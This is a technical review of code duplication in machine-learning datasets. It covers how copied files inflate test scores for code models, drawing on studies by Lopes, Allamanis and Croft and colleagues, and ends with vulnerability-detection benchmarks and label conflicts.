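Máj reports that even without these folders, 89% of the JavaScript files were duplicates, still the highest rate of the four languages. Web developers often copy a library into their project as a single file. Lopes and colleagues traced 80 of the most copied files outside `node_modules`, and 43 of them belonged to jQuery, a library for web pages.

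Java programmers copied libraries too, especially ones for building phone apps, but 60% of Java files were distinct. Lopes and colleagues do not isolate a reason. One likely factor is that Java libraries usually come as compiled archives, and the study counted only source files, so libraries copied in that form did not add to the count.

Code generators produced many of the near-duplicates. Lopes and colleagues inspected 20 SourcererCC pairs in each language and classed 17 of the Python pairs as automatically generated, all of them start-up code from the web framework Django. They classed 14 pairs as generated for JavaScript and 12 for Java, but only three for C and C++, where programmers had deliberately copied and adapted most of the files. Samples of 20 are too small to give precise shares, but the difference between Python and C++ is large.

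### Copied projects that are not forks

Excluding forks removes only the copies that GitHub records as forks. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, point out that GitHub's fork data misses copies that programmers make by cloning a repository instead of forking it on the site. A copy of a project from another hosting site is also hard to trace. An otherwise original project may still contain someone else's library.

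Lopes and colleagues looked for copied projects by comparing the token hashes of each project's files. If project A has four files and three of them also occur in project B, A is a 75% clone of B. The reverse figure can be much lower. If B has 20 files and four of them occur in A, B is only a 20% clone of A.

By this measure, 9% of Java projects, 11% of Python projects, 16% of C and C++ projects and 31% of JavaScript projects had at least 80% of their files in another project. Some projects had no file that didn't occur elsewhere. These made up 6% to 7% of projects in Java, Python, and C and C++, and 15% in JavaScript. One phone app template appeared intact in 1,746 projects. Several dozen students had apparently each uploaded the same C++ homework template without pushing any changes.

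### What this means for a random split

The counts set a minimum for how many test files would have a copy in the training set. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all files to training. A group of g identical files then produces, on average, g × 0.2^g test files with no copy in the training set. This is 0.2 for a file with no copies, 0.08 for a pair and 0.024 for a group of three, and it keeps falling for larger groups. On average, the share of test files with no exact copy in the training set is therefore at most the share of distinct files.

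At least 40% of Java test files would therefore have an exact copy in the training set. The minimum is 71% for Python, 73% for C and C++, and 94% for JavaScript. Counting near-duplicates raises these figures. If a file has a near match, the chance that the training set contains none of its matches is at most one in five, so at least 65% of Java test files would have an exact or near copy there. The figure is about 80% for Python, 85% for C and C++, and 96% for JavaScript.

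Few researchers train on every file they can find, and the projects they select may contain fewer copies. Among the 10,000 most-starred projects in each language, Lopes and colleagues found exact duplication of 9% in Java, 28% in Python, 41% in C and C++, and 44% in JavaScript. Choosing the projects with the most commits instead lowered the Java figure to 6% but raised the JavaScript figure to 66%. Popularity is therefore a reasonable filter for Java but a poor one for the other languages. Even if the data is split by project, one of the 1,746 copies of the phone template could end up in the test set and hundreds of others in the training set.

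Lopes and colleagues did not train a model, so their counts help estimate how many test items have a copy in the training set, but not how much those copies raise scores. Allamanis built on their work to measure this effect and found some scores inflated by up to 100%.

### Later counts

More recent studies also find large numbers of copies, although none repeats the 2017 count exactly. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (Gilot, Wrigstad and Darulova, 2025) randomly sampled GitHub projects, excluding forks, and kept files that were written in any of 51 statically typed languages and contained keywords for calculations with decimal numbers. Of these 13.2 million files, 61% were exact duplicates and 63% were duplicates under a rule much like the 2017 token hash. The small gap again suggests that people rarely edit the files they copy. The sample excluded projects smaller than 50 kilobytes or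 active for less than two months, so abandoned student exercises can't account for most of the copying.

In the 2017 data, 55% of the Java and C/C++ files combined were surplus copies, close to the 61% that Gilot and colleagues reported. The two samples differ too much to show a trend. The later sample excludes JavaScript because it is not statically typed, but the related language TypeScript has a similar duplication problem. Of the 100 most duplicated files, 98 were in TypeScript, and one file from the web framework Angular appeared 27,136 times.

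Jahanshahi and colleagues report a figure that looks far lower. They traced nearly 16 billion distinct file versions through the histories of about 108 million open-source projects, after grouping forks with their originals, and found that only 6.9% of the versions had been copied to another project. About 80% of projects contained at least one copied file. But the 6.9% figure counts each version once, however many copies it has. If nine files occur once each and a tenth occurs 91 times, only 10% of the distinct files have copies, yet 90 of the 100 files are surplus. For a random split, the number of copies matters more than the number of distinct files copied, because a file that occurs 91 times is 91 times as likely to supply any given test item as a file that occurs once.

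## Allamanis 2019: the same models scored with and without copies

Allamanis measured how many points copied files add to a score. He trained models on data that contained copies and scored each model twice, once with copied files in the test set and once without them. The paper dates from 2018, and he presented it at a conference in Athens in October 2019.

The models in Allamanis 2019 are outdated now that programmers use language models that write whole programs, but its experimental design and its program for finding copies are still in use. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), a study of models that look for passwords and other secrets in code, uses the same matching rule with the same thresholds.

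### Matching files by names and literals

Allamanis followed the general approach of SourcererCC, the clone detector from the 2017 study, but wrote a new program because SourcererCC's licence restricts some uses. The program keeps only a file's identifiers and literals, so keywords, operators, punctuation and comments drop out. It then builds two records of what remains. The set T0 lists each distinct token once, and the multiset T1 also records how often each token occurs. Two files count as near-duplicates if

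J(T0) > 0.8 and J(T1) > 0.7.

The program computes the Jaccard similarity of two multisets by summing the smaller of each token's two counts and dividing by the sum of the larger counts.

The function `total` from the earlier sections has six distinct identifiers and literals, which occur 13 times in all. The check for negative input repeats `n`, `0` and `1` once each and adds no new tokens, so the two versions have a set similarity of 1 and a multiset similarity of 13/16, or 0.81, and they match. Renaming `sum` to `acc` leaves five of seven distinct tokens in common (0.71) and nine of 17 occurrences (0.53), so that copy fails both tests. In practice, the program would skip all these versions because it ignores files with fewer than 20 identifiers.

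Each test rules out false matches that the other would accept. The set test alone would match a file that calls a function five times with one that makes the same call five hundred times. The multiset test alone could match two files that both use `i` constantly but differ in most of their rarer names.

The set test is usually harder to pass. Two files with 100 distinct tokens each must share at least 89 of them, whereas two files with 100 token occurrences each need to share only 83. SourcererCC required 80 out of 100 in the 2017 study, though it also counted keywords.

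Allamanis chose the thresholds by testing values on a small C# dataset and reports that the results don't depend much on them. The program compares files directly instead of using MinHash. It took five hours on a 16-core machine to process a JavaScript dataset of 112,000 files, or about 6.3 billion pairs. To save time, the program groups files linked by a chain of matches without checking that the files at the ends of the chain match each other. Allamanis found that this didn't reduce accuracy here.

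Allamanis also inspected 200 random matches by hand, 100 from a JavaScript dataset and 100 from a Java one, and judged all of them to be real duplicates. This suggests that the true rate of false matches is probably below 1.5%, although no second person checked his judgements. Inspecting matches can't reveal copies that the program missed. Any such copies would have stayed in the deduplicated test set and raised the score on it, making the measured inflation too small.

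### Copies left in ten cleaned datasets

Allamanis ran the program on ten datasets that researchers used to train models of code. Their creators had all taken steps to remove exact copies of files, but every dataset still contained duplicates.

| Dataset | Items (thousands) | Surplus copies | Test items with a copy in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | 79.8 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Python-150k | 126.0 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
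| Python docstrings v1 | 105.2 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | 28.3 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Java-Large | 1,863.4 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete | 70.4 | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112.0 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,853.7 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Python docstrings v2 | 194.6 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode (Java) | 229.3 | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The last column is the expected share if a random split puts 60% of the items on the training side. The items are single functions in Concode, the two docstring datasets and Python Autocomplete, and whole files in the other datasets. Allamanis suspects that the file-based datasets might also show more duplication if he counted functions instead of files.

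According to the paper's text, the cross-set share is lower than the share of surplus copies, but in its table the cross-set share is higher in every row. The table is right, because a count of surplus copies leaves out one member of each group, while any member in the test set can have a copy in the training set. For a pair of files, the surplus share is 50%, but if one is in the test set, there is a 60% chance that the other is in the training set.

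The chance that a group of v copies ends up on both sides of the split is

1 − k^v − (1 − k)^v,

where k is the share of items on the training side. The subtracted terms are the chances that all copies land in training and that all land in the test set. With k = 0.6, the formula gives 48% for a pair, 72% for a group of three and 84% for a group of four.

All ten datasets contain a smaller share of copies than the 2017 GitHub collection. Allamanis attributes this to size, since that collection was orders of magnitude larger than any of them. Their builders had also left out most unpopular projects and some exact copies. The kinds of duplicates that remained differed by dataset. In JavaScript-150k, most near-duplicates were different versions of one file or configuration files with different values. Java-Large had more exact clones, along with old versions and boilerplate. Allamanis had built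 C#-19 and removed duplicates only across projects. Its remaining duplicates were mostly within projects, and many came from code generators.

### How repeats shift an average

Repeated items change any average over a dataset, whether it is a test score or the error that a model minimises in training. Suppose a dataset has N items, of which M are distinct, and the distinct item x_i occurs c_i times. If f(x_i) is the score on that item, the ordinary average is

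average = (1/N) × Σ c_i f(x_i).

Writing c_i as 1 + (c_i − 1) separates one copy of each item from the surplus copies:

average = (1/N) × Σ f(x_i) + (1/N) × Σ (c_i − 1) f(x_i).

The left-hand sum has one term for each of the M distinct items, and the right-hand sum covers the N − M surplus copies. Let s = (N − M)/N be the share of surplus copies. Then M = (1 − s)N and N − M = sN, so

average = (1 − s) × (mean over distinct items) + s × (mean over surplus copies).

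Allamanis calls the last term the duplication bias. One version of the paper divides the sum over surplus copies by M instead of N − M, which gives the right average only if exactly half the items are surplus.

For example, a test set of five files might contain file A three times and files B and C once each. If a model scores 90% on A, 40% on B and 50% on C, its ordinary average is 72%, while its mean over the three distinct files is 60%. The formula also gives an ordinary average of 72%, since s is 0.4 and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72.

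A researcher can correct the average by weighting each item by 1/c_i and dividing by the sum of the weights. The three copies of A then count as one file, and the average returns to 60%. With exact copies, this gives the same average as keeping one file from each group. With near-duplicates, it keeps every version but counts each group once. The same weights work in training, where a file with fifty copies would otherwise influence the model fifty times as much as a file that occurs once.

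Weighting duplicates within the test set can't correct for files that also appear in the training set. If file A is in both sets, the model may score 90% on it because it memorized the file, and counting A once instead of three times still leaves that score in the average. The researcher has to remove A from one of the sets or report its score separately.

### Four ways to score a model

Allamanis distinguishes four conditions by which copies remain in each set.

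| Condition | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fully biased | All copies | All copies |
| Cross-set biased | All copies | Includes files with a copy in the training set, but no repeats within the test set |
| Unbiased test | All copies | No copies of either kind |
| Fully unbiased | One file per group | No copies of either kind |

At the time, published scores were usually fully biased. Deduplicating the whole dataset, then training and testing on the result, gives the fully unbiased score, but the gap between the two scores has several possible causes. The smaller training set may make the model worse, though the model also uses less of its capacity on repeated files, which may make it better. Repeats within the test set can also move the score either way.

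The fair comparison is between the cross-set biased score and the unbiased test score, because both come from the same trained model and so differ only because of the files in the two test sets. The unbiased test score is also the one that matters to users whose own code contains no copies, since they get a model trained on the duplicated data.

Allamanis omits the fully biased scores because duplicates within the test set shift them arbitrarily, which would obscure the effect he wanted to measure. But he notes that they were always very close to the cross-set biased scores. This suggests that duplicates within the test set barely changed the scores in these experiments, and that nearly all the inflation came from test files duplicated in the training set.

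### Next-token prediction with and without copies

The most detailed experiment uses a small neural network that predicts the next token in a JavaScript file. The network represents each of the previous few tokens as a vector of 128 numbers and uses these vectors to rank the 10,000 most common tokens in the dataset. If the right token isn't among the 10,000, the prediction counts as wrong. Allamanis assigned 50% of the files in JavaScript-150k to training, 10% to validation and 40% to testing, and averaged the results over five random splits.

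| Measure | Test with copies | Test without copies | Retrained without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Mean reciprocal rank, all tokens | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Mean reciprocal rank, identifiers | 0.224 | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity, identifiers | 55.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

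Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit when the model ranks the correct token below first place. The correct token scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third, and so on. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

According to the paper's abstract, duplicates inflate some scores by up to 100%, and according to its introduction, users see performance up to 50% worse than reported. Both figures describe the same gap in identifier accuracy, between the reported 17.7% and the 8.6% measured without duplicates. That gap is 9.1 percentage points, which is 106% of the lower score and 51% of the higher one.

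Copies raised identifier accuracy more than any other result in the table. Across all tokens, they raised accuracy by six points, or 12%. Brackets, semicolons and keywords are easy to predict in any file, so having seen the file before helps little. A rare function name is almost impossible to guess unless the model has seen it, and a copied file contains that name in the same place.

We can't use the weighted average from the first section to calculate accuracy on copied files alone from these figures, because that requires the share of test *tokens* in copied files, and Allamanis reports only the share of files. The two shares will differ if copied files are longer or shorter than the others.

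### Naming, completion and documentation

Allamanis repeated the comparison with four stronger models, each built for a different task. code2vec, a neural network, names a Java function from its body. JsNice restores variable names in JavaScript, and PHOG completes JavaScript code; neither is a neural network. Seq2Seq writes a docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function. BLEU scores its output from 0 to 100 by how closely the word sequences match those in a human-written docstring.

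| Model | Measure | With copies | Without copies | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12% |
| JsNice | Accuracy | 55.0 | 34.4 | 37% |
| PHOG | Accuracy, identifiers | 61.4 | 48.9 | 20% |
| PHOG | Accuracy, text strings | 43.9 | 25.6 | 42% |
| Seq2Seq | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

JsNice and PHOG used the same dataset as the small neural network, yet the relative falls on that dataset range from 11% for predicting any token to 51% for predicting identifiers. Java-Large has practically the same expected share of copied test files, and code2vec lost 12% there. So a reader can't use the share of copies in a dataset to work out how much to take off a score. The results for JsNice and PHOG also show that methods other than neural networks can benefit from copies.

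The paper excluded a fifth task because it had too few copies to study. In this task, a model picks the right variable for a gap in a C# program. About 11% of the files in C#-19 are surplus copies, but they are mostly generated files with few variables to choose between, so duplicates made up only 0.5% of the test questions.

JsNice's creators told Allamanis in private correspondence that users often submit bundled libraries, as the first section mentioned, so the tool has to be trained and tested on every version. He agreed, and noted that the dataset with duplicates is the true one for this use. His figure of 34.4% applies to a different use, restoring names in code that nobody has seen before. Someone who mostly submits bundled libraries could expect accuracy closer to 55.0%, if known files are as common in their submissions as in the test set.

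JsNice was also an exception when Allamanis retrained the models on deduplicated data. Its accuracy on the clean test set fell further, from 34.4% to 29.4%, perhaps because the additional data had helped it more than the repetition had hurt it. He concludes that training with duplicates almost always made the other models worse, since part of a model's capacity goes to learning the copies. The evidence is mixed. Retraining raised code2vec's F1 from 44.7 to 46.0, but it left the small network's overall accuracy almost unchanged and made it slightly worse on identifiers. PHOG's accuracy on text strings fell from 25.6% to 24.5%. Removing copies from the training set is therefore a separate decision from removing them from the test set, and it doesn't reliably improve the model.

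### Why larger models gain more from copies

Allamanis trained versions of the small network with shorter and longer vectors to see how a model's size affects the inflation. The gap between accuracy with and without copies grew with vector length, both for all tokens and for identifiers alone. He attributes this to larger networks having more room to store the copied files.

This makes a test with copies unfair to small models. A larger network may well be better on new code too, but part of its lead in such a test comes from memorizing more of the training files. In the worst case, removing the copies reverses the ranking, as it does for the hypothetical models A and B in the first section.

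*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), a later study with the same design, found that removing copies reversed the ranking of two models. Allamanis reports no such reversal. The later study compared five models that write one-sentence descriptions of Java functions. It kept the training set of 69,708 functions and removed duplicates from the test set, which shrank from 8,714 functions to 6,449. With the copies, Astattgru scored 27.1 BLEU and CodeNN 26.0. Without them, Astattgru scored 7.5 and CodeNN 8.9.

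However, the reversal appears under only one of the six BLEU variants the study used. Under the other five, CodeNN was already ahead with the copies included. The two best models kept their ranks throughout. A more robust finding is that Rencos, the best model, scored much higher as the researchers added more copies to the test set. Rencos looks up similar functions in its training data before it writes a description, so when a test function is a copy, it can find the answer there.

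Newer work on language models mostly agrees that model size matters. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), the code-writing model CodeParrot reproduced more of its training data than its smaller version did, and code that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that of Allamanis, in which dozens of models trained on text that included varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Larger models benefited more at any number of copies. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) also reports a greater benefit for larger models, using translation tests and models of one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

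*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that score inflation from contamination grows with the number of parameters but shrinks as the model trains on more text. When both increased together, as they usually do in practice, it found no clear trend. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found that larger models memorise a greater share of their training text, but that more capable models don't necessarily do so. A researcher comparing two current models therefore can't assume that the larger one benefited more from copies, and has to score both without them.

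### What a split by project removes

If Java-Large were split by file, about 24.1% of its test files would have a near-duplicate in the training set. Allamanis found that the share is only 8.9% under the dataset's supplied split, which is by project. Splitting by project therefore removes most of the overlap without any deduplication, but it leaves the near-duplicates that different projects share.

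Allamanis did not score models on data split by project. LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, did this with a network that describes Java functions, using 2.1 million functions with machine-generated code removed. They split the data at random four times by function and four times by project. The network averaged 23.0 BLEU on the function splits and 17.4 on the project splits, a difference they call a false boost. Leaving machine-generated code in the data raised the project-split average only to 18.0, but scores varied much more from split to split.

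The 5.6-point difference should not all be attributed to copying, because functions from one project also share names, conventions and subject matter, which a model can learn from functions that only loosely resemble the test function. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* gives a sense of how much this matters by comparing splits by function and by project on two datasets that had already been deduplicated. On one, the NCS model's score fell from 25.2 BLEU with the split by function to 6.7 with the split by project. On the other, which comes from the functions that LeClair and McMillan collected, it fell from 29.0 to 18.1.

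A change of split can reverse a ranking even when no exact copies remain. Nie and colleagues removed test functions that were exact duplicates of training functions and then compared code2vec with code2seq, another model that names functions. Both models faced the same test functions after training on different selections of data:

| Training data | code2vec, F1 | code2seq, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Includes other functions from the test projects | 57.9 | 46.5 |
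| Only other projects | 16.7 | 33.0 |

Nie and colleagues attribute this to how the models produce names. code2vec picks a complete name from its training data, which works well when that data includes similar names from the same project. code2seq builds a name from parts and works better on unfamiliar projects. Their main findings stayed the same when they also removed near-duplicates.

By contrast, *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* found that the ranking of its models hardly changed with the split. All five generate descriptions word by word or adapt retrieved ones, so none depends as much as code2vec does on the complete answer being in the training data. Splitting by project therefore tests more than removing copies does, and its effect on a comparison depends on the models.

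### Are copied files simply easier?

Because the training is fixed, the model is the same in both tests, but the test files differ. If copied code is easier to predict even for a model that has not seen it, part of the gap that Allamanis measured does not come from memorization.

For someone choosing a completion tool, the score without copies is the relevant one, whatever causes the difference in scores. The cause matters for the claim that models memorise, and for predicting what would happen if they were trained on cleaner data.

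Models may score higher on copied files because they memorized the copies or because those files are easier. Comparing two models on the same copied files, when only one trained on copies of them, would separate these explanations. Allamanis trained models without duplicates but reports their scores only on the clean test set. His finding that larger networks gain more from copies fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because larger networks might also improve faster on easy files.

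*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) made this comparison for web pages. Its researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on a large collection of pages, some on the original collection and some on a version with near-duplicates removed, then measured perplexity on held-out pages. The models did about equally well on pages without a near-duplicate in the original collection, but those trained on deduplicated data did clearly worse on pages that had one. Both kinds of model were scored on the same pages, so the pages' difficulty can't explain the difference.

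Part of the gap may still exist because duplicated pages are easier to predict. When the researchers prompted the models with the opening of a training page, even those trained on deduplicated data reproduced the real continuation more often for duplicated pages than for unique ones. The researchers suggest that their deduplication was not strict enough, but more predictable text would have the same effect.

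The evidence for code is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), models that had seen the test functions scored higher on them than models that hadn't, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of four tasks.

Such a comparison works only if the researcher removes the whole group of duplicates from one model's training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how much a model's performance on a text depends on having that text in the training set. Texts with many near-duplicates scored low on this measure, because the models trained without the text had probably trained on its near-duplicates. With code, a researcher who removed only exact copies could wrongly conclude that a much-copied file was easy, when both models had trained on some version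 of it.

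## Four vulnerability datasets scored again without shared functions

A vulnerability detector labels a function vulnerable if it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and safe otherwise. A model that recognises a function from training can repeat its label. Croft and colleagues tested how much this helps by applying Allamanis's comparison to four datasets of C and C++ functions. Removing the copies lowered the detector's score by four-fifths on one dataset and barely changed it on another.

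### Where the labels come from

Nobody can be sure that a function is safe, so dataset builders infer labels from indirect evidence. Each of the four datasets uses a different kind of evidence.

Big-Vul takes its functions from commits that fixed known vulnerabilities, found through links in public records called CVEs. If a fix changed a function, the old version counts as vulnerable. All other functions in the same files count as safe. According to *StagedVulBERT* (2024), this produced 10,900 vulnerable and 177,736 safe functions from 348 projects.

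Devign's creators searched commit messages for security-related keywords, then checked by hand the commits that seemed to fix vulnerabilities. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) counts 9,769 functions from the video software FFmpeg and 17,549 from the emulator QEMU. Some papers call the dataset CodeXGLUE, after a collection of benchmarks that includes it.

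D2A labels functions using a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws without running the code. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that D2A's creators ran the analyser Infer on six projects and compared its warnings before and after bug fixes. A function counts as vulnerable if the warning disappeared after the fix, and as safe if it remained.

Juliet is an artificial dataset that the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software created to test static analysers, according to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026). A generator produces small programs from known patterns of flawed code, each with a vulnerable version and a corrected one.

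### Copies with the same label

Croft and colleagues used Allamanis's program, which compares identifiers and literals, but lowered its minimum length to five tokens because functions are shorter than files. With this setting, the program no longer skips `total`, and it matches the function with the version that checks for negative input. The two count as duplicates only if their labels agree, since the added check could fix a flaw.

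Croft and colleagues define uniqueness as the share of functions that have no copy with the same label. Every member of a group of copies counts as not unique, whereas the earlier counts of surplus copies left one member out. By the same arithmetic as in the first section, putting 80% of functions in training gives a range for the share of test functions affected:

| Dataset | Functions | Vulnerable | Uniqueness | Test functions with a copy in training |
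|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 5.8% | 0.830 | 14–17% |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.6% | 0.899 | 8–10% |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 1.4% | 0.021 | 78–98% |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 36.8% | 0.163 | 67–84% |

D2A contains so many copies because its creators scanned many versions of each project, and a function can enter the dataset again for each line that Infer flags. Each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average, and over 94% of the dataset consists of Type 1 clones. Two of the six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, are also forks of each other. Juliet's generator makes new test cases by slightly changing the control flow, function calls or literal values, and the corrected code often stays exactly the same.

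Big-Vul and Devign contain successive versions of the same function, as well as functions that programmers copied and renamed. They also contain similar short functions that do different things, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. The program counts these as duplicates, so 17% somewhat overstates the copying in Big-Vul.

### LineVul with and without copies

Croft and colleagues tested LineVul, which had outperformed earlier detectors. It uses CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code, to process a function as a sequence of tokens and classify it. They split each dataset at random five times, using 80% of the functions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They then compared LineVul's scores on the test sets with and without cross-set duplicates.

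| Dataset | Precision, with → without copies | Recall, with → without copies | MCC, with → without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.920 → 0.922 | 0.765 → 0.762 | 0.830 → 0.829 |
| Devign | 0.680 → 0.651 | 0.428 → 0.399 | 0.284 → 0.244 |
| D2A | 0.961 → 0.741 | 0.630 → 0.049 | 0.774 → 0.141 |
| Juliet | 0.939 → 0.962 | 0.945 → 0.799 | 0.909 → 0.814 |

MCC fell on every dataset, and the fall was statistically significant on all but Big-Vul. As in Allamanis's experiments, the share of copies does not reliably predict how far the score falls. MCC fell by 82% on D2A but only 10% on Juliet, which has nearly as many affected test functions. Devign has fewer affected test functions than Big-Vul, but its MCC fell significantly, by 14%.

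Recall fell more than precision because the copies removed from the test set included many vulnerable functions that LineVul had flagged correctly. Removing correct detections lowers both measures, but it lowers recall more when misses outnumber false alarms. In a test set with 1,000 vulnerable functions, the D2A scores would correspond to 630 correct detections, 370 misses and about 26 false alarms. Removing only 600 of the correct detections would lower recall to 30/400, or 0.075, but precision to 30/56, or 0.54. The actual experiment also removed some misses and false alarms, because they were copies too.

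On D2A, a recall of 0.049 means that LineVul found only about one in twenty of the vulnerable functions it had not already seen in some form. This figure is uncertain because so few of these functions remain. D2A has about 18,700 vulnerable entries, so a test set contains about 1,900. If these are unique at the same rate as the rest of the dataset, only about 40 have no copy elsewhere.

The weighted average from the first section applies to recall, because recall is a percentage of vulnerable functions. If vulnerable functions have copies as often as other functions do, LineVul found 5% of the new vulnerable functions in D2A and roughly 64% to 79% of the copied ones. In Devign, it found 40% of the new ones and about 70% to 75% of the copied ones. In Juliet, it found 80% of the new ones and at least 97% of the copied ones.

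LineVul's high recall on new Juliet functions may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of flaw, because the clone detector can miss two programs from the same template if they differ enough. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) groups the 28,881 test cases in Juliet's Java edition into 928 families, about 31 each, and keeps each family on one side of the split. It doesn't report any model's score on this split, so the effect of the stricter separation remains unknown.

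Function names could also reveal the labels. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes that each C or C++ test case has a vulnerable function called `bad()` and a corrected one called `good()`. If a researcher leaves these names in the text, a model can use them to predict the labels without learning anything about flaws.

### Why Big-Vul's score did not move

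The most likely explanation is that the copies in Big-Vul are mostly safe functions. Each time a fix changes a file, every function in that file that the fix doesn't change can enter the dataset as safe. A file with ten fixes can therefore add the same safe function ten times, while a vulnerable function normally enters once, when someone fixes it.

Correctly labelled safe functions are true negatives, which don't affect precision or recall. They do enter MCC, but when they far outnumber everything else, MCC is close to

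√(precision × recall).

For Big-Vul, this gives 0.839 with copies and 0.838 without, close to the reported 0.830 and 0.829. Removing thousands of easy safe functions from the test set can therefore barely change any of the three scores.

Croft and colleagues don't break down the duplicates by label, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. The 0.003 fall in recall is compatible with very different amounts of memorisation. If only 1.5% of vulnerable test functions had a copy in training, LineVul could have found 96% of those, compared with 76% of those without a copy. If 15% had a copy, it found about 78% of them and gained almost nothing from the copies in training.

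In the second case, LineVul must have had some other way to tell the labels apart. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) trained a classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, where the best published detector scored 0.96. On DiverseVul, a later dataset, it scored only 0.11. Word frequencies in Big-Vul evidently differ between vulnerable and safe functions in ways that have little to do with how the code works. The result doesn't prove that LineVul uses these differences, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge. The word-count classifier may also have benefited from copies, since a copied function has the same word counts.

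Some leakage may also come from related functions that aren't copies, since a random split can put parts of one vulnerability in both the training and test sets. In *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024), LineVul's precision and MCC fell significantly when all parts of a vulnerability were kept in the same set. But the new training set also contained more vulnerable functions, which alone can make a detector raise more false alarms.

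The null result therefore applies only to the copies that Croft and colleagues removed, and LineVul may do much worse in practice. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, tested four detectors, including LineVul, on the complete code of ten projects from Big-Vul. F1 fell by up to 91 percentage points, partly because vulnerable functions are so rare in complete projects that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

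*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports a much larger figure for Big-Vul, with 94.36% of its before-and-after pairs identical. This figure does not measure copying between functions. It is almost exactly the share of safe functions, which are in the dataset because the fix left them unchanged.

### Identical functions with opposite labels

A detector gives identical functions the same answer, so if their labels differ, it gets at least one wrong. Such copies can therefore lower a test score, although copies with matching labels tend to raise it. Croft and colleagues measured consistency as the share of functions that had no copy with the opposite label, counting functions as copies if they were identical apart from layout and comments. They then removed the conflicting copies, first from the test set alone and then from the training set too.

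| Dataset | Consistency | MCC with conflicts | MCC, consistent test set | MCC, both sets consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.999 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| Devign | 0.991 | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| D2A | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.748 |
| Juliet | 0.750 | 0.910 | 0.987 | 0.999 |

In D2A, the same function can receive the same warning at many commits. If one commit edits the flagged lines and the others don't, the function gets both labels. Most of these conflicting entries are labeled safe, and LineVul learned to predict that label. It detected no vulnerable functions until Croft and colleagues removed the conflicts from training, so they also removed them before testing the effect of copies on D2A.

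Juliet's conflicting labels come from helper functions that write data without checking it. The same helper appears in a vulnerable program that passes it dangerous values and in a safe program that doesn't, so its label depends on calling code that the detector isn't given. The training and test sets behind the 0.999 score still shared duplicates with matching labels, because Croft and colleagues tested label conflicts and duplication separately.

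In Devign, the same fix can appear on several branches (parallel lines of development), and the creators sometimes recognised it on only one. Big-Vul's conflicting labels come from flaws that nobody had noticed yet. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a file with functions A and B. A first commit fixes B, so A enters the dataset as safe. A later commit fixes A, so the same unfixed text of A enters again as vulnerable. They found that 15% of the vulnerable functions in ReVeal, another dataset built from fixes, also appeared as safe.

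Merging datasets creates more label conflicts. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) combined Big-Vul with two later datasets, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and found that 10.5% of the distinct vulnerable functions were also labeled safe. Of these 2,707 functions, 2,210 had conflicting labels in different datasets. Big-Vul's consistency of 0.999 is not directly comparable with the 10.5%, because it is a share of all functions, most of which are safe.

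Near-duplicates with opposite labels are even more common in datasets that include the fixed version of each function. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) built such a dataset, VulSpot, and counted functions as near-duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their 5-token shingles. Under a random 80:10:10 split, 57% of the vulnerable test functions in C and C++ had a near-duplicate in the training set, and 50% had their own fixed version there. Keeping all functions from a commit in the same split lowered the first figure to 16%. The rule that Croft and colleagues used would not remove the fixed versions. The effect of these versions on a score is hard to predict because they can cause errors in a model that relies on memorization.

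### Later tests on Java and on repair

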